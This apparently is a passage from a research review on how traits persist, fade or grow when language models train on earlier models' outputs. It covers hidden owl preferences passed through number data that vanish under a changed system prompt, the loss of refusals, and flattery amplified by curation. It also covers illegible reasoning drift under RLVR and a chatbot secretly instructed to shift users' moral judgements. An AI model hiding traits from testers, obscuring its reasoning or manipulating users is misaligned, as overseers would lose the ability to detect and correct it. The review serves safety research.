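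The behavioural test used 20 questions that invited the model to choose an animal, such as which species a podcast should cover. Each model answered every question three times, and a keyword search counted the answers that mentioned owls. The original model mentioned none in 300 answers. A human rater judged whether 340 answers expressed a preference for owls and agreed with the keyword search on all of them.

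They also measured the trait inside the model. As a language model processes a question, it represents the text so far as long lists of numbers called activations. Fine-tuning the teachers on owls had shifted these activations in a consistent direction, v. For each later model, the researchers calculated

score = v · ( h_model − h_original ),

where h is the model's activations at the end of the question. If the teacher moved 100 units in this direction and a student moved 58, the student has 0.58 of the teacher's value. The researchers built v from the teachers of the other two chains, so no model was scored against its own teacher.

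| Generation | Answers that mention owls | Activation score, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 55.6% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 21.1% | 0.58 |

Most of the loss came in the first round, when the training data changed from text about owls to numbers. After that, both measures fell more and more slowly. From generation 1 to 5, each model kept about 86% of its predecessor's rate of owl mentions, and from generation 5 to 10, about 93%.

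The activation score at generation k was proportional to k^(−0.11). Vo and colleagues fitted this curve to the first seven generations, and it predicted the scores for the next three to within 0.002. If the curve continued to hold, the score would fall by only about 7% each time the number of generations doubled, and would still be 0.45 at generation 100.

With only 180 answers per generation, the data are too noisy to show whether the preference would eventually disappear from the models' answers. A curve that levels off fits the rate of owl mentions slightly better than one that falls to zero. But that curve levels off at 23%, and the rate had already fallen to 21.1% by generation 10.

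### A trait that does not show

These figures come from tests with Qwen's default system prompt, which tells the model it is Qwen, a helpful assistant. All the models in the chains had trained with this prompt. When Vo and colleagues replaced it with an empty one, the generation-10 models didn't mention owls in any of their 180 answers, while the teachers still mentioned them in 80% of theirs.

But the activation score remained positive on every question, at about 30% of its usual level. The researchers then took the average difference between each generation-10 model's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations. At the strongest setting they report, the original model mentioned owls in 19% of its answers, even with the empty prompt. The same procedure produced no mentions of owls when they used a model from a control chain that had never had an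 owl teacher.

So the final models still contained a change that could produce the preference, even in a setting where they didn't express it. The most likely reason is that the students had learned to associate the preference with the default prompt. A developer who tested them with a different prompt would probably have concluded that the trait was gone.

The added change was almost as large as the activations, so this was a strong intervention. A positive activation score is also weak evidence on its own. In a fourth chain, the teacher did not pass on its owl preference, yet under the default prompt the later models scored 15 to 18% of their teacher's value. Adding their difference to the original model produced no owls at the reported settings. A developer looking for an unknown trait also couldn't build this measure, because it requires a teacher known to have the trait.

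The three successful chains are not typical. Vo and colleagues gave eight teachers the preference, and all eight named owls in every test answer. The share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%, because some teachers kept writing words when asked for numbers. Vo and colleagues chose one of the three teachers used in these chains in advance, and the other two because most of their output passed.

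Transmission depended heavily on the amount of data. The teacher in the failed chain supplied only 444 usable sequences. When the researchers trained students on 444 sequences from one of the successful teachers, owl mentions fell to 4%, compared with 37% for the full set in the same test. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples. A hidden trait might therefore not be passed on if one model's output is only a small part of a mixed training set. Vo and colleagues didn't test mixtures, nor did they apply safety training that might have removed the owl preference.

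However, counting only owls could miss part of what the students learned, because a trait that seems to fade may partly be turning into a related one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers favourite colours, animals, cities and trees and measured the effect on students' preferences for related answers. A teacher that favoured emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. In the owl chains, 12 of 360 answers from generations 5 and 10 expressed a preference for another species, compared with none of 960 from a comparison group that included the original model and the teachers.

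### Does the effect depend on low-rank fine-tuning?

Almost all the evidence on hidden traits in open-weight models comes from *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales the correction. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts a million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000.

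Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is a by-product of this method. They trained students on 10,000 number sequences at different ranks. The table shows how often the students named the teacher's favourite animal. Before training, they named cats 9.5% of the time and owls 1.3% of the time.

| LoRA rank | Cat | Owl |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 10.9% |
| 16 | 29.8% | 17.3% |
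| 64 | 10.6% | 21.4% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 2.1% |

The effect rose and then fell as the LoRA rank increased, and it disappeared under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. At rank 64, the rate for owls dropped from 21.4% to 1.0% when the researchers tested the same students with an empty system prompt, a drop similar to the one in the ten-generation chains. When they applied the LoRA correction only while the model processed the word "Qwen" in its default prompt, most of the effect remained for cats and eagles. They conclude that subliminal learning is fragile and an unreliable way to pass on behaviour.

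Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found no subliminal learning in three models under full fine-tuning. But they see low-rank training as a clue to how the effect works. In their account, telling a teacher model that it loves cats shifts its activations in one main direction, which leaves faint traces in the numbers it writes. A student trained on those numbers learns to shift in nearly the same direction. Removing this shift from trained students eliminated more than half of the acquired preference.

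Their account also predicts which traits students will acquire. They added the shift for each of 16 animals directly to an untrained model's activations. For four of them, including frogs and rabbits, adding the shift didn't make the model name the animal, and students didn't acquire those preferences from numbers either. Students can still learn a shift under full fine-tuning, though less strongly and less consistently. On this view, the mechanism works under both LoRA and full fine-tuning, but full fine-tuning makes it too weak to notice.

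The two teams also disagree about the training algorithm. Blank and colleagues found that plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight, did not transmit preferences. Nief and colleagues found that it transmitted them about as well as the usual method, but Blank and colleagues say they could not reproduce this result.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026) tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found that transfer fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate throughout, so the weak effect they saw at the lowest ranks may only mean that those students trained too slowly. Full fine-tuning on 25,800 examples again transmitted nothing.

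*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) is the main counter-evidence. It reports tests of the answers and images generated by students trained on 100,000 number sequences. At rank 256, the log-probability of the teacher's favourite answer still rose by 3.4 on average, a roughly thirtyfold increase in probability. Fully fine-tuned students of a teacher that favoured cats still generated cats more often than the original model.

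The larger dataset and differences in how each team measured the effect may explain some of the disagreement. An answer whose probability rises thirtyfold, from 0.01% to 0.3%, will still hardly ever appear in a sample, so a researcher who counts answers would miss the increase. I expect full fine-tuning to weaken hidden transfer a lot, but the evidence no longer supports the claim that it always removes the transfer.

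The answer affects how far the ten-generation result applies. Companies that let customers fine-tune their models often use LoRA, so hidden traits could pass through such services even if full fine-tuning blocked them. For developers who update all of a model's weights, the owl chains may overstate how long a hidden trait lasts. Roe and colleagues also used rank-16 LoRA, and two of them, Todd Nief and Ari Holtzman, worked on the study that calls subliminal learning a LoRA artifact. The traits Roe's team planted were visible in the text, so a fully fine-tuned model could presumably learn them too. Nobody has yet repeated the team's loops with full fine-tuning to see whether the traits would still mostly hold or fade.

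## Why some loops amplify a trait and others do not

Some traits took over a model within a few rounds and others faded, but the experiments differed in many ways at once. Four differences seem most likely to explain the results: which model each generation starts from, whether something pushes in the same direction every round, how much data each generation trains on, and whether the model's general ability survives. The table compares the main studies on these points, including *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, in which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and Mistral models on the models' own text for ten generations and measured how systematic the language was.

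| Study and trait | Start of each generation | Consistent push | Data per generation | Result for the trait | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roe and colleagues, planted traits, supervised | restart | none | 30 to 1,000 answers | mostly held or faded | usually fell if the trait grew |
| Vo and colleagues, owl preference | restart | none | up to 30,000 number sequences | faded slowly | unclear |
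| Guo and colleagues, systematic language | restart | mild, towards likely words | 50,000 passages | rose, then fell | unclear |
| Proskurina and colleagues, gender gap, half-synthetic text | restart | mild, towards likely words | 27,752 biographies | widened, almost all in one round | unclear |
| The same | carry-over | the same | the same | widened further | fell, but about as much with human text |
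| Wang and colleagues, political slant | probably carry-over | strong, towards the likeliest words | 1,518 articles | grew, then levelled off | mostly lost |
| Roe and colleagues, planted traits, preference training | restart | preference for the newest model's answers | for example 600 pairs | almost never grew | unclear |
| The same | carry-over | the same | for example 120 pairs | often grew | mostly kept |
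| Abdel Sadek and colleagues, refusals | carry-over | a cue or praise | one answer | refusals nearly vanished | kept at first |

The amount of data doesn't explain why some traits grow and others fade. The owl preference faded with thousands of examples per generation, while refusals vanished with one example. The starting model and the push are better explanations, but carry-over from the previous model and a strong push usually occur together, so we can't tell from most of these studies which one matters. The exception is Roe and colleagues' preference training, which changed the starting model but kept the kind of push the same.

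### Retention and push

A simple formula shows how these two factors could combine. It is an illustration and does not come from fitting any of the experiments. Let d(t) be the strength of a trait at generation t, in points above the original model's level:

d(t+1) = r · d(t) + s

Suppose each generation retains a fraction r of the trait, and each round then adds a push of s points. If r is 0.9 and there is no push, the trait falls to about 35% of its starting level after ten rounds, as in the earlier example of lossy imitation. With a push of 5 points, the trait settles at s/(1 − r), or 50 points. If r is 1 and the push is still 5 points, the trait rises by 5 points every round.

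| Round | r = 0.9, no push | r = 0.9, push of 5 | r = 1, push of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 36 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| 20 | 6 | 44 | 100 |

Restarting mainly affects r, because a fresh model acquires only the part of the trait that its predecessor's answers convey. With carry-over, the trait is already in the weights and stays there unless training removes it, so r should be close to 1.

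This would explain why preference training with restart had so little effect. If r is 0.5, a push of 5 points per round can never raise the trait above 10, and three quarters of that rise happens in the first two rounds. In the one restart setting where Roe and colleagues saw the trait grow, the growth stopped after the second generation.

The push can grow with the trait, as the gap between preferred and rejected answers did in the carry-over version of that experiment. If the push is a fifth of the trait's current strength and r is 0.9, the trait grows by 10% a round, from 10 points to 26 after ten rounds. A push can also fade to zero, which may be why refusals survived when Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the teacher fixed. But the formula can't explain how their harmless cues became a push towards compliance.

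The amount of data matters too, because a model that sees more examples usually copies a trait more faithfully. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) studied chains of learners who teach one another a language. They show that what the first teacher taught eventually disappears if training sessions stay the same length, but that a slight, steady increase in length is enough to preserve it. This means r has to approach 1 quickly enough. If a trait loses a quarter of its strength in the first round, a ninth of what remains in the second, a sixteenth of what remains in the third, and so on, half of its original strength survives indefinitely. If it loses a tenth of what remains in every round, it eventually disappears.

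### The learner's own bias

The formula so far treats imperfect copying as simple loss, but a learner that misses part of a trait usually fills the gap with what it was already inclined to do. Cognitive scientists have studied this in *iterated learning*, where each person learns from the previous person's output and then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out where such a chain ends up in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*.

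Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, P(h), which gives the probability of every hypothesis h before the learner sees any data. After seeing data d, the learner updates this to

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

Griffiths and Kalish suggest thinking of the prior as the amount of evidence a learner needs before adopting a hypothesis, so it doesn't have to be a conscious belief. For a fine-tuned language model, the prior would represent everything the base model already tends to do.

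Suppose each learner samples a hypothesis from its updated probabilities, so that it adopts a hypothesis with a probability of 70% in 70% of cases. Suppose too that the current generation's hypotheses happen to follow the prior. Each dataset d then appears with probability P(d), and the chance that the next learner adopts h is

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = Σ P(d | h) · P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible datasets. The last step works because the probabilities of all the datasets that h could produce add up to 1. A chain that has reached the prior therefore stays there. The theory of Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before, adds that the chain will approach the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain isn't stuck in a fixed cycle. The first dataset influences the chain only once, whereas the prior influences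 every generation.

For example, suppose a model is either a flatterer, which flatters in 90% of its answers, or a plain speaker, which flatters in 10%. The prior probability of becoming a flatterer is 20%, and each model learns from a single answer by the model before it. If the first model is a flatterer, the chance that a later model is also one is 63% after one round, 43% after two and 23% after five. Flattery planted in the first model therefore fades until the chance settles at the prior of 20%. If the first model is a plain speaker, the chance rises from zero to the same 20%.

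Learning from ten answers instead of one doesn't change the chain's end point, but the distance from the prior takes about 290 rounds to halve instead of about one. This agrees with Roe and colleagues' finding that larger training sets kept traits stable. The end point may therefore not matter to a developer who trains each generation on thousands of informative examples.

### Learners that pick the best hypothesis

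The result changes if a learner always picks the most probable hypothesis. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, can be seen as a version of this, so this kind of learner may be the better comparison for language models. The table shows the long-run share of flatterers in the same example.

| How the learner chooses | Prior of 20% | Prior of 5% |
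|---|---|---|
| Samples a hypothesis | 20% | 5% |
| Picks the most probable | 50% | 0% |
| Picks the most probable, but half the questions leave no room for flattery | 8% | 0% |

With a prior of 20%, one flattering answer raises the probability of "flatterer" to 69%, so the learner picks "flatterer". After one plain answer, it picks "plain speaker". The learner therefore copies whatever it sees, and the prior has no effect. With a prior of 5%, a flattering answer raises the probability only to 32%, so every learner picks "plain speaker" and the trait disappears after one round. If half the questions are sums, which both kinds of model answer the same way, the learner picks "plain speaker" whenever it sees one, because the prior favors it. Flatterers then become rarer than the prior alone would make them.

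So a chain of such learners can exaggerate a bias or be unaffected by it, depending on what information the data contain. A small difference in the prior can also determine whether a trait survives.

Both versions assume that every learner has the same prior. This holds in a restart design, where each generation begins as the same base model, but not in a carry-over design, where each generation's training changes the starting point of the next. A carry-over chain therefore has no fixed prior to return to, which may be the underlying reason restarting makes such a difference.

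### Iterated learning in language models

Ren, Guo and colleagues applied this theory to language models in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (2024). They assume that each model picks the most probable hypothesis and then generates data for the next model. They conclude that the chain will settle on a peak of the prior among the hypotheses that pass any filter the developer applies, and they call this amplification of bias guaranteed.

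That claim seems too strong, since these learners can keep switching between two hypotheses, as in the flattery example with a prior of 20%. But it doesn't conflict with the fading that Roe and colleagues observed. The base model's own bias should grow, and they measured planted traits that ran against that bias.

Ren and colleagues first tested the idea with a puzzle about five objects, some of which switch on a light. A model received a few examples, wrote a rule, and used it to generate examples for the next copy. The weights never changed, so this resembles a restart design in which all learning happens in the prompt. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral. Over the rounds, almost all the probability in each chain settled on a single rule out of 243.

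To give the models a known leaning, the researchers renamed one object "screen" and added an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. The models became increasingly confident that the screen didn't switch on the light, although the true rule left this undetermined. When the original rule provided little evidence against the leaning, the leaning took over completely in five of the six prompt versions. It grew less readily when the evidence was stronger.

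Checking each rule against the original examples kept the rules accurate but didn't stop them from favoring "off". With one version of GPT-3.5, the final rule explained an average of 7.7 of the eight original examples when an outside program did the checking, and 4.8 without a check. Yet the final rule treated the screen as "off" in 80% of runs with the program and 70% without it. Rules that favored "off" could still fit all eight examples, so the program couldn't rule them out.

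In another test, models repeatedly invented acronyms based on their predecessors' acronyms. Four of the first 20 acronyms (20%) were common words, which a model would probably know well. After the loop, about 94% were. When the researchers passed on only uncommon acronyms, the final share of common words was 25%. This is good evidence that a loop can amplify a model's existing preference and that selection can limit this effect, at least when the models learn from prompts.

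Ren and colleagues' test with changing weights is harder to interpret. They trained Llama-2-7B with repeated DPO, using another model to rank its answers by helpfulness. The answers kept getting longer, well past the length of those from ordinary RLHF. Ren and colleagues treat this as amplification of the model's own bias, but the judge may also have preferred long answers, which would have pushed the model toward them from outside. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed the growth while the answers remained helpful. A stronger instruction made them less helpful.

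Guo and colleagues tested loops with restart and changing weights. They measured how closely similarity in meaning matched similarity in sentence structure. In unfiltered loops, this score rose to 0.47 by generation 3, then fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Their explanation is that models favour regular patterns, which at first make language more systematic. But nothing in the loop requires the text to communicate anything, so simplification continues until useful distinctions disappear.

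The researchers repeated the loop with artificial, completely regular text to check whether the early rise came only from removing irregularities. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. The fall is clear, but a rise of 0.02 is weak support for the first half of the explanation. Keeping the 70% of passages that did best on comprehension tests sustained the score, while keeping a random 70% did not. The models also generated text with settings that favour likely words, so their learning bias may not be the only cause of the change.

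For a restart loop with no push, then, iterated learning predicts that planted traits will fade and the base model's own leanings will return. Restart experiments by Roe et al. and Vo et al. mostly fit the prediction about planted traits. Researchers have tested the prediction about the base model much less, because they usually score only the trait they planted. To test it, they would also have to measure habits the base model already had, such as hedging or agreeing with the user, and see whether these became stronger than in the base model. The gender gap in Proskurina et al.'s biographies may be one such habit, since nobody planted it.

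The owl experiment doesn't fit the simplest version of the theory. A Bayesian chain eventually loses the same fraction of its remaining distance from the prior every round, but the owl preference lost a smaller fraction each time. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the preference had several components that faded at different rates, leaving the most durable ones at the end.

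### Does growth ruin the model first?

Roe and colleagues call amplification "self-defeating" when it makes the model less coherent. If it always had this effect, amplifying a harmful trait would make a model useless before making it very dangerous.

The refusal experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are a clear counterexample. The loop eventually limited itself, but only after the models had stopped refusing, and they kept their other abilities until then.

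The researchers' limit of 5% broken answers partly explains why the models they reported were coherent, but training still had to produce coherent, compliant models for them to select. The models also didn't always break down quickly. For one on-policy version of Qwen3 14B, the researchers selected a model that had gone through the 20 training requests 50 times, or 1,000 updates.

A model's compliance rate can overstate how harmful its answers are. The team also used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests on which a judge scores the harmfulness of each answer. After off-policy training on selected harmless requests, Qwen3 14B complied with 83% of the requests on SORRY-Bench, but its average harm score on StrongREJECT was only 24%. The model may have complied with some requests without giving very useful answers. This is little reassurance in general, because the 32-billion-parameter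 Qwen3's scores rose by about 65 percentage points on both tests after training on harmful requests.

Whether a growing trait damages the model probably depends on how it grows. Narrowing to a few typical phrases strengthens a trait but also makes the writing worse. A push can change the opening words of a refusal without affecting the model's ability to do arithmetic. A developer who relies on falling test scores as a warning would therefore be most likely to miss changes caused by a push.

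### When reward changes the language

Reward can also change something it doesn't measure. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable reward* (RLVR), a model writes out its reasoning and then gives an answer, and training rewards it only if the answer is correct. This is a form of carry-over, because each update builds on the last and uses text from the latest model. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) examines what happens to the reasoning text.

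*Language drift* is the KL divergence of the model's distribution from that of human language. Supervised training on a fixed dataset provably bounds this drift as long as the model keeps fitting the data at least as well as before. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't bound it, since the wording can change in any way that still leads to correct answers.

In the formula, r is close to 1 for the wording because nothing pulls the wording back. Even random pushes then add up. If each round moves the wording 5 points in a random direction along a line, its typical distance from the start after 100 rounds is 50 points when r is 1, but only about 11 when r is 0.9.

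The theorem shows that unlimited drift can happen under RLVR, but doesn't show that it will. Sullivan and Koller therefore trained three base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on school maths problems, with five runs per model for each training method. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and tried to guess the answer. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised training, even between versions with similar accuracy. For Qwen there was almost no difference.

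Sullivan and Koller think drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three small models and one set of problems.

The runs also drifted in different directions. Llama models trained with RLVR from the same starting point were worse at following one another's reasoning than models trained on human-written solutions were. The same was true of Gemma models. This looks more like accumulated random changes than a return to leanings the models share.

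Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn. They take this as a sign that keeping reasoning legible may reduce performance, but the theorem doesn't establish that. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. As a model answers correctly with ever greater certainty, its measured drift from the human distribution grows without limit, even if it reasons in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone can produce this effect, but they still count it as language drift.

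An older experiment suggests a way to counter some of this drift. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) had two agents translate French into English and then English into German. When training rewards only the final German translation, the English can become a code that only the agents understand. In earlier work on such agents, "an old teaching" had come to mean "an old man".

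Lu and colleagues copied the agents and trained the copy for reward. The original sender, which writes the messages, then imitated the copy's messages for a limited number of steps, and the process repeated. The agents kept more of the normal language and did better at the task than under the other methods tested, probably because regular language is easier to learn in a short time than an odd code. Imperfect imitation, which made planted traits fade in other loops, here removed unwanted changes.

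### The experiment that would decide

To measure the effects of restarting training and selecting for the trait separately, researchers would have to run four loops with the same trait, starting strength and amount of data per generation. Two would restart from the base model every round, and two would continue training from the previous round's weights. In one loop of each pair, a judge would choose the more flattering of two answers from the current model 60% of the time. In the other, the judge would choose at random.

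Sycophancy would be a good trait to test, since Roe and colleagues' preference experiments left it out. Every loop should update all the weights, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues did so while Roe and colleagues used LoRA, and that difference could also explain part of the disagreement. An extra restart loop should train for as many total steps as the carry-over loop, in case longer training alone strengthens the trait. Each generation would need tests of the trait, the base model's other habits and general ability.

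The loops would also have to run for many rounds. If each round pushes a trait up by 5 points, a loop that retains 90% of the trait from one round to the next and a loop that retains 100% differ by about one point after three rounds. The difference passes 15 points, the threshold that Roe and colleagues used for growth, only in round ten.

The most informative loop would combine restarting from a clean model each round with a preference for flattery. If each model copies the chosen answers perfectly, as Ferbach and colleagues assume, flattery will keep spreading through the data even though the weights are reset. If copying is imperfect, flattery should level off. Continued growth would mean that restarting, the defence that Roe and colleagues' results support, doesn't protect a developer whose users keep choosing flattering answers.

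## Whether human data can hold values in place as it holds distributions

Restarting each generation from a clean model limits what passes through the weights, but users' preferences can still change the data. The usual remedy for model collapse acts on the data directly by keeping human data in every training set. This works well against random error, but its success against selection depends on how much human data there is and how strongly curators favour one kind of output.

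Ferbach and colleagues worked this out in a second version of their curation model. In each round, a fraction f of the training data comes from a fixed reference distribution, p_ref, such as human data. The rest consists of outputs that curators picked from the current model. If the next model fits this mixture perfectly, the probability of an output x becomes

p_new(x) = f · p_ref(x) + (1 − f) · p(x) · H(x),

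where H(x) is the factor by which the curators' choices make x more or less common.

Without curation, H is 1 for every output. A disposition that appears in 2% of the reference data then settles at 2% for any f above zero, though it returns to that level more slowly when f is small. This is why even a modest share of real data can hold a distribution in place.

With curation, a model that starts as a perfect copy of the reference data moves away from it in the first round, because curators pick some outputs more often than others. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r is the reward, then stays above its level in the reference data by at least

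f²(1 − f) · ((K − 1)/K) · Var[e^r] / e^(r*),

where K is again the number of outputs a curator chooses from, r* is the highest reward, and the variance is that of the reference data.

### Where a mixed loop settles

In the flattery example, flattery again has a reward advantage of 0.5, and it appears in 2% of the reference data. The table shows how far a model can move, giving the share of flattering answers after many rounds, calculated from the mixing formula.

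| Real share of each training set | Choosing from 2 answers | Choosing from very many |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 28% |
| 20% | 13% | 51% |
| 10% | 56% | 75% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The last column jumps because flattery can spread faster than real data dilutes it. While flattery is rare, curation multiplies its share by about 1.65 each round, and mixing in a fraction f of real data multiplies the result by 1 − f. If f is below 39%, the product is above 1 and flattery keeps spreading until it is common. With 10% real data, its share would end up near 75% even if only one human answer in a million were flattering. Real data would still slow the spread. Starting from 2%, the share after ten rounds would be 48%, compared with 75% without real data.

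Real data does prevent a complete takeover. If a fraction f of the training data is real, every output keeps at least f times its share in the reference data, so with 10% real data, plain answers can't fall below 9.8%. The same limit keeps rare refusals in the reference data from vanishing, but they could still become ten times rarer, so this protection may not help much.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the drift, measured by KL divergence:

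KL(p, p_ref) ≤ log( f / (1 − K(1 − f)) ).

The limit exists because one round of curation among K outputs can make an output at most K times as common. If curators choose between two answers and two thirds of the data is real, no output can become more than twice as common as in the reference data, so flattery stays below 4%. But the theorem requires the share of real data, f, to be above (K − 1)/K. For Midjourney's four pictures, that share must be above 75%, and when curators choose among very many outputs, the theorem gives no limit.

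In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs, the reward was a classifier's confidence. This reward had made the classes increasingly unequal when the model trained only on curated images. With two thirds real data, the classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before levelling off, as the theory predicts.

Zhang and colleagues prove a related result for two models that train on each other's outputs. If the share of real data is large enough, each model's final alignment score differs from its score under purely real data by at most an amount proportional to the synthetic share. Below that threshold, the guarantee no longer applies.

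A developer can't choose a safe share of real data without knowing how strong the curators' preferences are. If curators choose a flattering answer over a plain one 52% of the time, 8% real data is enough to keep rare flattery rare, but if they choose the flattering one 88% of the time, about 86% of the data must be real.

### What counts as real data for values?

This all assumes that the reference data shows the conduct a developer wants. Choosing reference data for distributions is fairly easy, because a model of human writing should match human writing. But text from the web is not a sample of how an assistant should behave. People on forums insult each other, claim expertise they don't have and mention their children, none of which an assistant should copy. Few of them have ever had to refuse a stranger's request for help with a nerve agent, as an assistant may have to.

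Human text could still preserve some things that matter for values. Russo and colleagues found that people give a much wider range of moral reasons than language models do, so keeping people's own reasons in the training data should help later models represent that range. But doing so wouldn't settle how a model should act on those reasons.

A developer could instead use the first model's outputs as the reference, which Ferbach and colleagues' theorems also allow. Later models would then stay close to the first one and keep any faults it had.

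For values, then, a developer needs a different *anchor*, a fixed source outside the loop that pulls each generation back towards it. The main candidates are human judgements about which answers are better, a written standard, and behavioural tests that are not used in training, although each of these can also change.

### Human preferences can follow the model

Preference data seems well suited to holding a model's values in place because people judge the model's conduct directly. But people may prefer flattery, in which case training on their choices would move the model in the direction the developer wanted to avoid. Their views may also shift towards those of the models they use.

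Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such a loop can lead a whole population to a false belief. In their mathematical model, many users and one chatbot try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes new, noisy measurements and tells the chatbot what they believe. The chatbot combines these beliefs and reports the result to everyone. The users treat the report as independent evidence, although it contains their earlier opinions, so they count those opinions twice. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence.

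Suppose there are U users, the chatbot gives each user's belief a weight of a, and each user gives the chatbot's belief a weight of b. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group will never settle on the truth if

U · a · b > 1.

New measurements add evidence at a steady rate, while recycled evidence is multiplied by U · a · b each time around the loop, where U is the number of users and a and b are the weights. If this product is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially and outweighs the new measurements, so early errors become permanent. With 100 users, this happens if both weights are above 0.1.

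Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition, but it depends on the chatbot treating every user as a separate source and adding up their confidence. If the chatbot were only as confident as the average user, *a* would be 1/U, and lock-in would require people to trust the chatbot's belief more than their own.

They also simulated the process with 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano playing users and another playing the chatbot. The topics were four opinions from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, the simulated users converged on a view near one extreme. Language models may defer to an authority more readily than people do, so the simulation is mostly an illustration.

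Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and picked out those related to morality, politics or religion. They then measured how far apart two concepts from users' messages typically were on the tree.

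This measure of diversity fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The result was clearer when the service switched to a newer version of a model. On the main measure, diversity turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis linked new releases to lower diversity, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

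Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every other explanation and don't know why diversity dropped. For example, a new version may be better at some tasks and so change what people use it for. The measure tracks which moral subjects people bring up, and a narrower range of subjects doesn't mean anyone has adopted the model's opinions. The study is therefore weak evidence for the full loop, in which models change people's values and then learn from the changed values.

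There is better evidence that a chatbot can change people's moral judgements. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a 9-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, among a smaller group, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had not discussed in moral terms barely changed. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

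The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled this out as the explanation. But the chatbot was instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary assistant. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites several studies in which language models made their users' work or views more alike, and suggests that this could feed back into training.

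A developer could avoid the problem by keeping preference data from before people used chatbots, since that data can't change. But it doesn't cover situations that arose later, such as an AI agent deciding whether to spend its user's money.

### A written standard depends on who applies it

A written standard does not depend on users' changing tastes. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, for instance, mostly gives reasons for the conduct it sets out and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. Its wording changes only when Anthropic edits it, but Claude helps turn the text into training data.

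The interpretation can therefore drift while the wording stays the same. Suppose a standard tells a model to be frank about flaws in users' work. One judge might pass a review of an essay only if it mentions all three of the essay's serious flaws. If a few reviews that mention only two get through by mistake, the next judge may learn to accept two. People can catch this by rating a fixed set of answers themselves and checking whether each new judge agrees with their ratings.

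A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. This matters more as developers replace human judges with models. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this shift and includes some methods in which the model being trained scores its own answers.

In an early study, *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues had models criticise and rewrite their own work for ten rounds, keeping a rewrite only if the model gave it a higher score. When GPT-4 translated Yoruba into English, it at first rated its own work 8.1 points higher than a human rater did on a 25-point scale. After ten rounds the difference was 14.6 points, although the rater saw no measurable improvement in the translations.

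This can happen even if a judge doesn't prefer its own work. If its scores contain random errors, keeping only the higher-scoring rewrites favors those it overrated by chance. Feedback from a separate model that had access to a correct translation reduced the overrating, and the translations then improved.

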